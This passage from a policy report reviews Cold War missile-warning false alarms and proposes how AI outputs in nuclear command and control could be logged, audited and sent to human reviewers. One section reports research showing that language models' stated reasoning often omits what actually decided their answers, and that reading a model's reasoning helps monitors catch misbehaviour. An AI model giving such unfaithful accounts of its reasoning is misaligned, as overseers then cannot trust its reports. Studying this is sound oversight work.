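The best-known false alarm is also the most poorly documented. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the system reported that the United States had launched missiles. According to an account by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, as summarised by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, the system reported five Minuteman missiles about 20 minutes from Soviet territory. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve many more, so he judged the alarm false.

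Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Orlando writes that he took no action, although procedure required him to report the attack. In interviews years later, Petrov recalled telephoning his superiors after about five minutes to report a false alarm. In that version he did what a reviewer should do and passed on a judgement along with the data. The usual explanation for the alarm is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds set off the satellite sensors. Accounts based on his recollections add that ground radars detected nothing, but too late to affect his first decision. No published Soviet log or inquiry report confirms the timing or the radar check, or shows whether any forces went on alert.

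The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits the doubting officer alone with stopping a retaliatory launch. Orlando likewise thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered one. Both claims assume that everyone above Petrov would have accepted a warning of five missiles without asking the same question he did or waiting for radar confirmation. They might have, since relations with Washington were very tense and a frightened leadership could have read the warning differently. But Petrov's account can't establish this, because he could describe only his own reasoning.

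His reasoning also depended on what kind of attack he expected. It would have failed against a small strike meant to kill the leadership or destroy the command system. It would have been useless in November 1979, because the simulation showed more than enough missiles to look like a first strike.

### What the inquiries found and changed

Reports by Hart and Goldwater in October 1980 and GAO in May 1981 both traced the November 1979 false alarm to testing on the live system. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but was turned down for lack of funds. Afterward, it got an off-site test facility costing $16 million.

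GAO attributed the June alarms to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages as well as the faulty chip. This was a useful distinction. Brown had to tell Carter in July 1980 that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again under test, so replacing it might not have fixed anything. The changes to the messages would help whichever component was at fault:

- NORAD replaced the zero-filled warnings with ordinary communications tests, so a damaged test message would no longer resemble an attack.
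- New software traced each message through its preparation to check that what went out matched what had come in. Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender attaches a short number calculated from the message and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, something has altered the message.
- A new display let NORAD's staff see what they were sending to the other command posts, and NORAD's commander had to release every outgoing warning.
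- SAC's duty officer stopped alerting the bombers on any indication. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with data received directly from the sensors.

Like other audits, the technical investigation found faults that nobody had been looking for. The Air Force checked more than 3,000 wires and corrected errors in the wiring and its documentation.

The two inquiries disagreed about why the computers were so poor. Hart and Goldwater blamed slow federal purchasing rules. GAO found no evidence for this and blamed divided management, along with an order that NORAD use standard military computers that did not meet its needs. GAO's explanation is more convincing because GAO compared the schedule stage by stage and found that buying the equipment took the normal 34 months and the long delay came afterwards. Hart and Goldwater also worried about divided management, but they wanted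 to keep the officers who decide whether an attack is under way separate from those who respond to it.

### Good judgement or good design?

Brown told Carter in 1979 that the systems had "worked as designed". Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that in June 1980 the electronics produced false information and people evaluated it correctly. These assessments are mostly right for the American alarms. Officers had direct sensor feeds so that they could make the comparison that exposed the errors. As far as the records show, nobody had to defy an order or overrule a superior.

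But the same design had required SAC to start its bombers' engines when its officers already had reason to doubt the warning. Brown defended this as a reversible precaution, since bombers caught on the ground would be lost. That is reasonable if the other side understands it as a precaution. When journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, a Pentagon official would not rule it out. In 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

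In the National Security Archive's summary, Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, says officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape for what he considers failures of organisation. He also says the same errors might have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. If the chip had failed on the evening of the March 1980 launches, satellites would have been reporting real Soviet launches while the screens showed 200 missiles. The officers would have lost the simplest reason to dismiss the numbers, although they could still have noticed that the screens at each post showed a different attack.

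By contrast, the case for individual judgement in the 1983 false alarm is plausible, but it rests on one man's recollection. It would be unwise to design a warning system that depends on having someone like him on duty.

A more basic limit is that these alarms can't show whether reviewers would recognize a real attack. Every warning of an attack on the United States or the Soviet Union has been false, so an officer who dismissed all of them without looking would have a perfect record. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the controllers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first, but they had no way to find out.

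The known cases are also the ones that ended well and became public. In the same June report, Brown promised to be "brutally honest internally" while making the repairs with "a minimum of publicity". The six-second alarm of 28 May did not become public until 2012. Blair wrote in the 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that its computers and communications equipment produced false data two or three times a year. NORAD kept no record of these incidents before June 1980, so nobody can now count the earlier ones or find out how close an officer came to believing one.

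## What must be recorded for an automated output to be audited?

Nobody can read the rule a learned model follows, so an auditor would have to rely mostly on records of what went into the model, what came out and what people did next. Those records would need to be better than the evidence from the old false alarms. Accounts still conflict over when Odom phoned Brzezinski and whether American bombers went on full alert in November 1979.

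### One record, field by field

A useful record traces one output from the sensor to the decision. The table lists the fields, filled in for an invented case. At 03:12 GMT, a satellite detects a hot plume over the North Pacific. A model that combines satellite and radar data labels it a missile from a submarine, and a warning analyst reports high confidence. No missile arrives, because the object was a research rocket whose operator had announced the launch two days earlier. The satellite's operators, the model's supplier, the display contractor and the analyst all deny making the mistake.

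| Field | What to store | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and source | Raw data, copied before any filter touches them | Satellite frames, 03:12:07 to 03:13:02; radar message at 03:12:40, "no object"; no launch notices supplied |
| Sensor health | Self-tests, outages, maintenance | Satellite passed its self-test at 03:10; radar not scanning that sector since 01:30 |
| Software and model version | Exact files, settings and alert limit | Program 6.2, model file 14, alert limit 0.80 |
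| Output and stated confidence | The model's result before the display formats it | "Submarine-launched missile, 0.91; radar: no data" |
| Alternatives suppressed | Other labels and tracks that the software hid or discarded | "Research rocket, 0.06", hidden because the display omits anything below 0.10 |
| What the screen showed | An image of the display | "MISSILE. HIGH. RADAR CONFIRMED" |
| Who saw it | Each person and console | Analyst at console 3, shift commander at console 1 |
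| How long they had | When the alert appeared, when the report was due, what they opened | Appeared 03:13:10; due 03:15:10; analyst viewed the satellite frames for 15 seconds |
| Decision and reason | The judgement, in the person's own words at the time | 03:14:50, "High confidence. Two sensors agree" |

An auditor works down the table and compares neighbouring entries. The satellite passed its self-test, and its frames show a real plume where the rocket's operator says the rocket was, so there was no sensor fault. The model received good frames and still classified a research rocket as a missile, which is a model error, although the missing launch notice would probably have helped. The model's output included "radar: no data", but the screen showed a radar confirmation. This was a display fault, because the display program treated any message from the radar as a confirmation, even one reporting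 no object.

The analyst's reason for her judgement was sensible, given what was on her screen. She could not have known from the frames she opened that the radar was not scanning. If the screen had correctly shown "no data" and she had still written that two sensors agreed, the error would have been hers. If she had been given ten seconds instead of two minutes, whoever set the deadline would bear more responsibility than she would.

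Without the screen image, the same record would show that the radar had no data and that the analyst claimed it agreed with the satellite, so she would almost certainly get the blame.

However, the auditor can't conclude from one record that the model is defective. If its confidence figures are accurate, it should be wrong in about nine of every 100 cases that it rates at 0.91, and this might have been one of the nine. To check whether the figures are accurate, the auditor needs many records with known outcomes. Space launches and missile tests can supply some of these records, but real attacks cannot.

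The table also has a large gap, because a launch that the model misses produces no output and therefore no record. The warning centre would have to keep all raw sensor data for some period, perhaps a month, along with a random sample of what its filters discarded. Auditors could then check a list of known launches for any that the software missed.

### Detecting changes to the record

After a bad decision, several people would have a motive to edit the record. Linked cryptographic hashes make editing detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. With a good modern function, no one knows a practical way to construct a different file that produces the same number. The redundancy check that engineers added to NORAD's messages after 1980 was good at catching accidental damage, but anyone who altered a message deliberately could calculate a new check value to match.

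The linking works by including each record's hash in the next calculation:

hash of record 2 = H(record 2, hash of record 1)

hash of record 3 = H(record 3, hash of record 2)

If someone changes record 1, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate all of them. To guard against this, the system can send its latest hash at regular intervals, such as every minute, to an office outside the operators' chain of command, which keeps a copy. If an operator rewrites the 03:13 entry at 04:00, the log's hashes will no longer match the office's copies. The office can also detect if the most recent records disappear.

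Hashes protect data only after it reaches the log, and a false sensor reading gets a hash as valid as a true one. The system therefore has to copy each field as close to its source as possible. For example, the screen image should come from the display itself, not from a program that reconstructs what the display should have shown.

Clocks matter because a difference of a few seconds can change an audit's conclusion. If the display's clock ran 40 seconds ahead of the radar's, an auditor might conclude that the analyst had ignored a radar message that had not yet arrived. Each site should therefore log its own time and the measured difference from a common reference. Navigation satellites provide a good reference, but an enemy can jam their signals, so the sites also need accurate clocks of their own. If the display's log contains the hash of the model's output, the output must have existed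 before that log entry was written, whatever the clocks showed.

### Replaying the alarm

An auditor can use the raw inputs and the archived model version to rerun the calculation behind the alarm. If the result is 0.91 again, the logged number came from the model, and nobody needs to look for a fault between the model and the log. The auditor still has to check separately whether 0.91 was a reasonable output.

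Rerunning a program to reproduce an earlier output fails more often than one might expect. A tracking program builds each track from earlier readings, so the auditor needs its internal state at the start of the replay as well as the data that arrived afterwards. A program that consulted a database may get a different answer if someone has since updated it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and switching off the randomness may not be enough to reproduce the original text.

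In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to a language model 1,000 times with the random choice switched off and got 80 different answers. The cause was rounding. A computer that keeps about 16 digits calculates (1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 1, so the order of the arithmetic affects the result. On a shared server, that order depended on how many other requests the machine was handling. After the team fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. A buyer of NC3 software should require a fixed order before fielding a model, because it can't be added to an alarm that has already happened.

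A replay that produces a different result from the original is also evidence. If the program is deterministic and the logged inputs appear complete, the mismatch suggests faulty hardware, an altered file or an input that never reached the log, though it may not show which. NORAD could not get its suspect chip to fail again in 1980, and a replay on working equipment would not have reproduced the fault either.

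Replay also lets the auditor test the effect of an input, for example by removing the radar message and running the model again. If the confidence stays at 0.91, the message made no difference to that output.

### Are the model's explanations evidence?

Many AI systems come with explanations of their outputs. One common kind, a feature attribution, scores how much each input contributed. For a satellite frame, it might be a heat map that highlights the plume. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for reasonably flexible models, some of the most popular methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would change if an input changed, which is what an auditor wants to know. A particular heat map may still be right, but nobody should rely on one, or record it as the reason for an output, without a further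 test. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can work better.

Newer methods trace the calculation inside the network. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one case, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough total on one path and working out the last digit on another. When they asked how it got the answer, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

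The second kind of explanation, in which a language model states its own reasoning, is more dangerous because it reads like testimony. Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average, so detail does not make an explanation more trustworthy.

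Those models are now old, and the rate varies between models and tasks. *Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) found that a reviewer who reads a model's reasoning catches much more misbehaviour than one who sees only its actions and answers, and that longer thinking generally helps. The findings are compatible because written reasoning often contains useful clues but can omit what decided the answer.

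An auditor can therefore treat a model's explanation as a lead. If the model's reasoning includes the claim that the radar confirmed the track, the auditor can check that against the radar data and replay the task without the radar message to test whether the claim affected the output. If the reasoning contains nothing suspicious, the auditor has learned very little. The record should include the explanation as an output of the model, separate from the analyst's reason.

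### Safety cases and independent tests

Records show what happened in particular cases. Before the system enters service, somebody also has to make a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use, with evidence attached to each claim. Its top claim might be that the warning software will not mislead an analyst about which sensors have detected a missile. Narrower claims, each backed by test results, would support it. One might be that the display always matches the model's output. The invented record disproves that narrower claim, so the owner of the safety case would have to reopen the case. The main practical advantage of a safety case over a folder of test reports is that people can tell which conclusions a new fault undermines.

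A safety case can also be written without a serious search for hazards. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and was full of errors, partly because the people writing it assumed that a plane with decades of service must be safe. People assessing a nuclear warning network could make the same assumption because it has never started a war.

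Independent testers are the obvious remedy, if they test the operators as well as the software. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing AI for NC3 with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. It also recommends simulated attacks on the AI to see how both the operators and the model behave, because a large model's opacity can let an attacker's changes spread unnoticed. In the invented case, a test of the model alone would have missed the false radar confirmation.

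### What the 2027 defence bills would require

Congress has come closer to requiring records for weapons than for warnings. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June, would require records of "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" that are good enough for a review after an engagement. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee put substantial portions of this bill into its defence bill, including the requirement to record target selection data and logic.

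The clause would be useful for a strike option but is poorly suited to a false alarm, because a warning program doesn't select targets and a false alarm that officers dismiss leads to no engagement. Kelly's bill also calls for these records only "to the maximum extent practicable". Its independent adversarial tests, which include jamming and spoofing, apply to weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision, so they would not cover warning software.

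The incident repository in the same bill covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, and it includes near misses and failures in how people and machines interact. The false radar confirmation would belong there. Under the bill, the Pentagon must model the repository on aviation safety reporting where practicable. In the best-known American system, pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes their names and cannot punish them. Kelly's repository would be inside the Pentagon, although operators could report concerns about a system's reliability "without fear of reprisal".

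The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, instead sets up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists the programme among the provisions that the full House passed in July. The draft's definition of an incident includes behaviour that could foreseeably have caused significant harm but didn't. Investigators would get timely access to logs, system data and model information, and the Pentagon could not retaliate against anyone merely for reporting in good faith.

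For the most serious problems, the draft requires the Pentagon to confirm that any fixes are in place "before continued operational use". This is a good rule for most software, but a missile warning centre cannot close for repairs, so it could comply only if its officers had practised working without the model.

Another clause of the House draft would require the Pentagon to set rules on "auditability, traceability, and accountability" for AI that materially influences decisions about using force. It is the most relevant clause in either chamber's bill because it plausibly covers missile warning, but it leaves the content of the rules to the Pentagon. The draft also calls for a registry of model versions, which replay would require, but only on platforms that serve many parts of the department. The registry would not cover a model built for a single warning system.

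Of these proposals, only Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* mentions nuclear command and control in connection with record-keeping. Its definition of high-consequence AI includes "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications." Before fielding such a system, officials would need logs and retention rules good enough for an investigation, as well as a written account of the system's known limits and failure modes. Suppliers of the most advanced models would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights or poisoned training data, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour such as deception. However, the list of uses that the defense secretary must designate as high-consequence includes nuclear targeting and launch but not warning, so a future secretary could try to exclude warning software.

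None of this was law at the start of December 2026. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, called the House programme the first of its kind and noted that many details were vague. It also warned that companies may hesitate to share unfinished models if they have to report vulnerabilities in them. This is a drawback, since testers can change the most when they have early access. A company could reasonably get more latitude for a prototype than for a model that feeds a live warning display.

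### What the log costs

An analyst with two minutes to judge a track should not spend thirty seconds of them filling in a form. Machines can capture every field in the table except her reason. She already states her reason aloud when she briefs her commander, so the system can record it. She can add a fuller statement after her shift, with its own time stamp so that nobody mistakes hindsight for what she thought at the time. If the logging equipment breaks, the warning must still go through, and the log should show the gap.

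Recording people also changes how they behave. An analyst who expects lawyers to replay her words may report medium confidence every time because it is the easiest rating to defend. Protecting analysts who make honest mistakes would reduce this problem but not remove it, since the record might still be used as evidence in a court-martial.

A stronger objection is that an enemy who read a year of such records could work out how to disguise an attack. The invented record contains the alert limit, the direction in which the radar was not scanning and how long an analyst took to decide. The Pentagon can encrypt the records, divide the keys between offices and delete routine data on a schedule. The office that holds the hashes doesn't need to read the records. The system should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, because someone could otherwise guess a short entry, calculate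 its hash and see whether it matched.

A logging system also connects to every part of the network that it records, which makes it an attractive entry point for intruders. Engineers can use a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so that an intruder in the archive cannot send anything back to the warning displays. Replays also need to be kept separate from the live displays, because archived alarms and simulated attacks look like a real nuclear attack. In November 1979, test data of this kind appeared on NORAD's live screens.

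## Which criteria should send an automated output to a human?

Human review has to happen before anyone acts on an output, but officers cannot examine everything that NC3 software produces, so someone has to decide in advance which outputs to review closely. Proposals commonly use three criteria: how complex the decision is, how much harm a mistake could do, and whether stakeholders are worried. All three help officials decide how thoroughly to test a system, but they are much less useful for identifying one bad output while a missile may be in flight. Triggers based on the state of the system, such as a disagreement between two sensors, are better for that.

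### Complexity

A computer can use complexity as a criterion only if someone has defined how to measure it. One option is to count the inputs that interact, where the effect of one depends on the value of another. A weak radar echo, for instance, might matter a great deal if a satellite has also detected a plume and hardly at all otherwise. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that could interact, and the 300 sensors behind Pathfinder form almost 45,000, which is too many for anyone to reason through. But the count barely changes between outputs of the same program, so it can identify which programs need more testing, but not which outputs are wrong.

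Conflict between sources varies from one output to the next. Suppose one program puts the probability that an object is a missile at 0.9 from infrared data, and another puts it at 0.2 from radar data. A rule could send the output to an analyst whenever the estimates differ by more than a set amount. The rule would have to distinguish a radar that has searched and found nothing from one that isn't observing the area. In Blair's timeline, radars cannot detect the missiles before minute 10, so for several minutes there is no second estimate to conflict with the first. A missile track that relies on one kind of sensor should therefore trigger a review even without a conflict.

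Engineers can also measure how far an input lies from a model's training examples. For a single measurement, they subtract the training average and divide by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread. If the plumes in the training data have an average brightness of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10, a plume of 150 is five standard deviations out. With several measurements, the calculation has to allow for how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance does this. For two measurements x and y, each expressed in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of r between them:

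distance² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose brighter plumes usually burn for longer, with a correlation of 0.9. A plume that is two standard deviations above average in both brightness and burn time has a distance of 2.1. An equally bright plume with a burn time two standard deviations below average has a distance of 8.9, because the combination is very rare even though neither value is remarkable on its own.

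An unfamiliar input is a useful warning that a model may be unreliable, but this criterion would probably have missed the false alarm of November 1979. The attack shown on NORAD's screens came from a test scenario, and a model trained on similar scenarios would have rated it as familiar. Such a model might rate a real attack as less familiar than a simulated one.

Simple outputs can also be dangerous. In June 1980 the faulty chip corrupted a single number in a message, the count of missiles. Any measure of complexity would have ranked that message among the simplest in the network, so a low complexity score should never exempt an output from review.

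Human review may add little when an output is complex. Major General Neuman argued that an operator cannot tell which message path is safe. If he is right, asking the operator to approve the most complicated routes would not help. It would be better to have the operator check something easier, such as whether the message arrived.

### Potential impact

An output's impact can be separated into three measures. Severity is the harm the output would cause if it were wrong and nobody noticed. Reversibility is whether anyone could undo the resulting action. Closeness is the number of independent checks left between the output and a launch order.

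The Federation of American Scientists memo uses criteria similar to severity and closeness. It calls for stricter oversight where a failure could directly affect escalation or the credibility of deterrence, and it ranks early warning and decision support above models of how warheads age. Including deterrence is sensible, because missing a real attack is as bad a failure as reporting a false one.

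Almost every task in NC3 can score high on severity. For example, a program that forecasts generator failures could miss one, causing a radar to lose power during a crisis, and the warning team would then have to judge a satellite alert without radar data. Anyone who knows the network could describe a similar chain of events for most of its parts. If officials score each task by its worst case, nearly all tasks get the top score, and officials can no longer use the score to decide where to put a reviewer.

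A task's name is not enough to decide whether a human should review its output. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish low-stakes tasks, such as making communications more efficient, from high-stakes ones, such as formulating strike recommendations. This distinction generally holds, but a program that speeds up routine messages becomes high-stakes if it delays an order to stop an attack.

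Better criteria are whether the resulting action can be reversed and how close the output is to a launch decision. Crews can shut down a bomber's engines but cannot call back a missile. A generator forecast passes through several people before it could influence a launch, while a confidence rating produced four minutes into an attack warning passes through very few. Reversibility can also mislead, because an adversary may respond to an action before anyone reverses it.

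A better way to use severity is to ask how much a review would reduce the chance of the bad outcome. Saltini and Pan borrow a method for this, the event tree, from civil nuclear power, where American regulators began quantifying accident risks with a 1975 study. An event tree starts with a fault and follows each safeguard that might stop it. In their example, an AI system hallucinates threat data. Redundant systems may correct the data, or operators may check them against the original source. If both safeguards fail, planners base strike recommendations on the false data.

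This could guide the choice of reviewers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model produces 20 false missile tracks a year and automatic checks catch 95 percent of them, leaving one. If an analyst with the raw data catches 90 percent of those that remain, a false track gets through about once a decade instead of once a year.

Now suppose a maintenance program misses 20 failing generators a year. Backup power fails to start in one of every 100 of these cases, and in one of every ten of those failures no other radar covers the gap, so the country loses coverage about once in 50 years. An engineer who reviewed every forecast and caught half the misses would reduce that to about once in 100 years. The engineer would therefore prevent one gap a century, compared with about 90 false warnings for the analyst. A coverage gap and a false warning aren't equally bad, but the analyst's job should clearly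 be filled first.

The arithmetic assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An analyst whose screen shows only the model's output will catch far fewer than nine errors in ten, and nobody has good data on the true figure. Saltini and Pan accept that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. This uncertainty is a serious problem for their main proposal, a ceiling on the yearly probability of an accidental launch. It matters less for deciding where to put a reviewer, because when one review is worth much more than another, even large errors in the estimates may not change which is worth more.

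### Stakeholder concern

Operators, commanders, allied governments, legislators and the public all have a stake in whether a nuclear warning is right, but only some of them can do anything about it in time.

An operator can object within seconds and may have the sensor data on a second screen. A commander can ask for another look within a minute or two. Canadian officers at NORAD are already in the room, but other foreign governments can help mainly by supplying facts. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket and could not rule out a missile attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews. During an alert, a direct line to the warning centre for such facts would be much more useful than a line for general concerns.

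Legislators and the public normally learn of an alert after it has ended, if they learn of it at all, so their concerns can only prompt an audit, and even that may take months. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military revised its general targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public. The revision envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It became public about two months later because Bloomberg obtained the document.

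Public concern also depends on publicity, which is a poor guide to risk. A chatbot at a weapons laboratory could attract more concern than a filter that discards satellite data. One answer is to require each complaint to name a system and a way it might fail. An office outside the operating command would then have to order an audit or refuse in writing within a fixed period, such as 30 days.

Operators need a faster way to dispute an output. If an analyst thinks a track is wrong but the model rates it at 0.95, the analyst presses a key to dispute it and selects a reason, such as "radar not scanning" or "known launch". The dispute then appears with the track on every later screen. The commander can still accept the track but must acknowledge the dispute first, and the logging system copies both entries to an office outside the chain of command. This applies the surety groups' rule on minority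 opinions to a decision that takes seconds, though a commander who has seen the objection could still be wrong to overrule it.

The channel must not give the analyst a veto, because one mistaken or disloyal officer could then delay the response to a real attack. Sending the warning on with the dispute attached avoids this. Requiring a specific reason discourages officers from disputing everything to protect themselves, and supervisors can talk to anyone whose disputes usually prove unfounded. But supervisors should be slow to punish, because an analyst punished for a mistaken dispute may stay silent about a real error later.

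Of the published texts, Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill comes closest to requiring such a channel. It would require procedures for "elevating uncertainty, anomalous outputs, or significant incidents for further human review". It would also give the responsible decision-maker the "practical ability" to pause or override a system, which is useful because an officer may have the authority to stop a program but not the time or means. The bill leaves the Pentagon to decide what happens after someone raises a concern.

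Someone also has to be available to handle the slower complaints. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office reported on the division that helps Pentagon staff follow the department's guidelines on responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the division had filled three of its ten posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

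### Signals from the system itself

Operators will not notice every problem, so some criteria should trigger review automatically. Low confidence is the easiest to use, because many models already calculate a score for each label. The rule should also consider the second-highest score, because an output of "missile, 0.48; research rocket, 0.45" needs human review more urgently than one in which every alternative scores below 0.05. But this trigger misses confident errors. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that generative models can present false content confidently, and how confident a language model's summary sounds may have little to do with its accuracy.

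Sensor disagreement is the criterion with the best record. Officers recognised the false attacks of 1979 and 1980 largely by comparing their screens with data that came directly from the sensors. An automated check should make the same comparison without relying on the program that merges the data. Otherwise one fault could both produce a false track and hide the disagreement that would have exposed it.

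A software change should trigger both an audit and, for a while, extra reviews. Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon rules have treated AI-written code as unverified input. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to safety or security. This is a good rule, but it doesn't cover what the program later produces. A warning centre could run the old and new versions side by side for a few months and send every difference in their outputs to an analyst. Most differences would probably be improvements, and reviewing them would also show the analysts how the new version behaves.

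Signs of intrusion need a different response, because an attacker who has altered the data may have altered the reviewer's screen as well. The reviewer has to check a source that does not pass through the affected computer. An enemy planning an attack could also set off intrusion alerts on purpose, so that officers would distrust a genuine warning a few minutes later. After an intrusion alert, officers should therefore seek confirmation of a warning from another source rather than discard it.

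The last signal is an unusual lack of detections. Every other trigger in this group needs an output or an alert, so none of them can catch a launch that the system has missed completely. Warning satellites routinely detect heat from fires, flares and other sources. If a satellite reports six such events an hour on average, and they occur independently at a steady rate, the probability of an hour with none is e⁻⁶, or about one in 400. An empty hour is a good reason to check the satellite, although it would still happen by chance about 22 times a year. Because the real rate would vary with the weather and the season, the system should compare each hour with similar hours in the past.

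All these signals depend on someone watching the system after it enters service. According to KJZZ, GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Ten is a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but monitoring is much easier to plan at that stage than to add later.

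### What triggers a review under existing schemes?

Most published schemes apply their criteria to a system or a type of use, before anyone switches the system on. The main American ones are Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, and two sets of rules for "high-impact" AI. One set was in the framework the Biden administration released in October 2024. The other is in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 for government AI outside national security systems.

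| Scheme | Trigger | What follows | Would it send one false missile track to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, Department of Defense | A new autonomous weapon, or a substantial change to an approved one | Senior officials review it before development and again before fielding | No |
| 2024 framework, now rescinded | AI output is a principal basis for a decision that creates significant risks to national security, rights or safety | Minimum risk practices, such as testing and monitoring | Not by itself |
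| M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety | Testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight | No, because it excludes national security systems |
| Gillibrand's bill, U.S. Senate | The defense secretary designates a use as high-consequence | Senior approval, continuous monitoring and procedures for raising odd outputs | Possibly, if the secretary designates warning |
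| Federation of American Scientists proposal | A failure could affect escalation or deterrence | Stricter tests of the model, its security and its operators | No |
| Saltini and Pan proposal | The estimated risk of accidental launch exceeds a ceiling | Designers remove an AI system or strengthen its safeguards | Only if designers choose human review as a safeguard |

Directive 3000.09 has the most precise trigger. It requires a new review of an approved weapon if the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the earlier approval covered. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon at each stage. The same list of changes would suit a warning model quite well, with "data sources" in place of "targets", because it covers changes in the model's surroundings as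 well as in its software.

The senior review has wide exemptions, which cover non-weapon systems, semi-autonomous weapons, and many defensive weapons. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which catalogues AI legislation, lists a provision that requires the defense secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain it.

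One of the directive's design rules does apply while a weapon is operating. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must stop or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". The equivalent for missile warning would be a model that sends a case to an analyst whenever the data fall outside the conditions in its certificate. NSPM-11 defines robustness partly as maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions". That is a good aim for designers, but it does not justify leaving the analyst out of these cases.

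The directive may already be out of date. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered an update and required the Pentagon to review the directive every year, but at the start of December there was still no public report of the update. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's alert, warns that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Such a change would be consistent with the April targeting doctrine, which suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. In response to Bloomberg, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". As Liang notes, the Senate committee's defence bill would write the existing review process into law. That would make it harder to drop the process in an updated directive.

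The "principal basis" test in both high-impact schemes may miss programs that affect what people see before they decide. A program that drafts a strike option would probably meet the test, but one that classifies missile tracks might not, because officials could argue that the analyst's judgement is the principal basis for the warning. A filter that discards data is even less likely to qualify, because the people making the decision never see that data. M-25-21 does not apply to NC3, but it could influence the rules that do, because NSPM-11 directed officials to make their policy for national security systems as consistent as appropriate with requirements like those in M-25-21. If they copied this test, they should extend it to any program that removes information before a person sees it.

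Gillibrand's bill avoids that problem by covering any NC3 use in its definition, but its mandatory list leaves out warning. The list's only nuclear entry covers targeting and launch, including uses that another section of the bill forbids. A separate entry for AI that supports lethal targeting might cover some planning tools. Whether warning software is included would depend on how the secretary read the definition, or on a general entry for uses that could cause "strategic surprise" or major mission failure. Adding "warning, planning and communications" to the mandatory list would fix this.

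Saltini and Pan want rules to specify the result and leave the method open. They cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's example of a skydiving rule that requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or automatic device. They argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop specifies a method and creates a false sense of security. They have a point, since a person who approves everything adds no safety. But nobody can observe the yearly probability of an accidental launch the way an inspector can check whether a parachute opened. Until someone can estimate that probability reliably, rules that require particular reviews are easier to enforce.

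### Six tasks as an example

The table below is an original illustration, and no government has published such a scheme. The times for warning tasks fit within the three minutes that the warning team has in Blair's timeline.

| Task | Trigger | Reviewer | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
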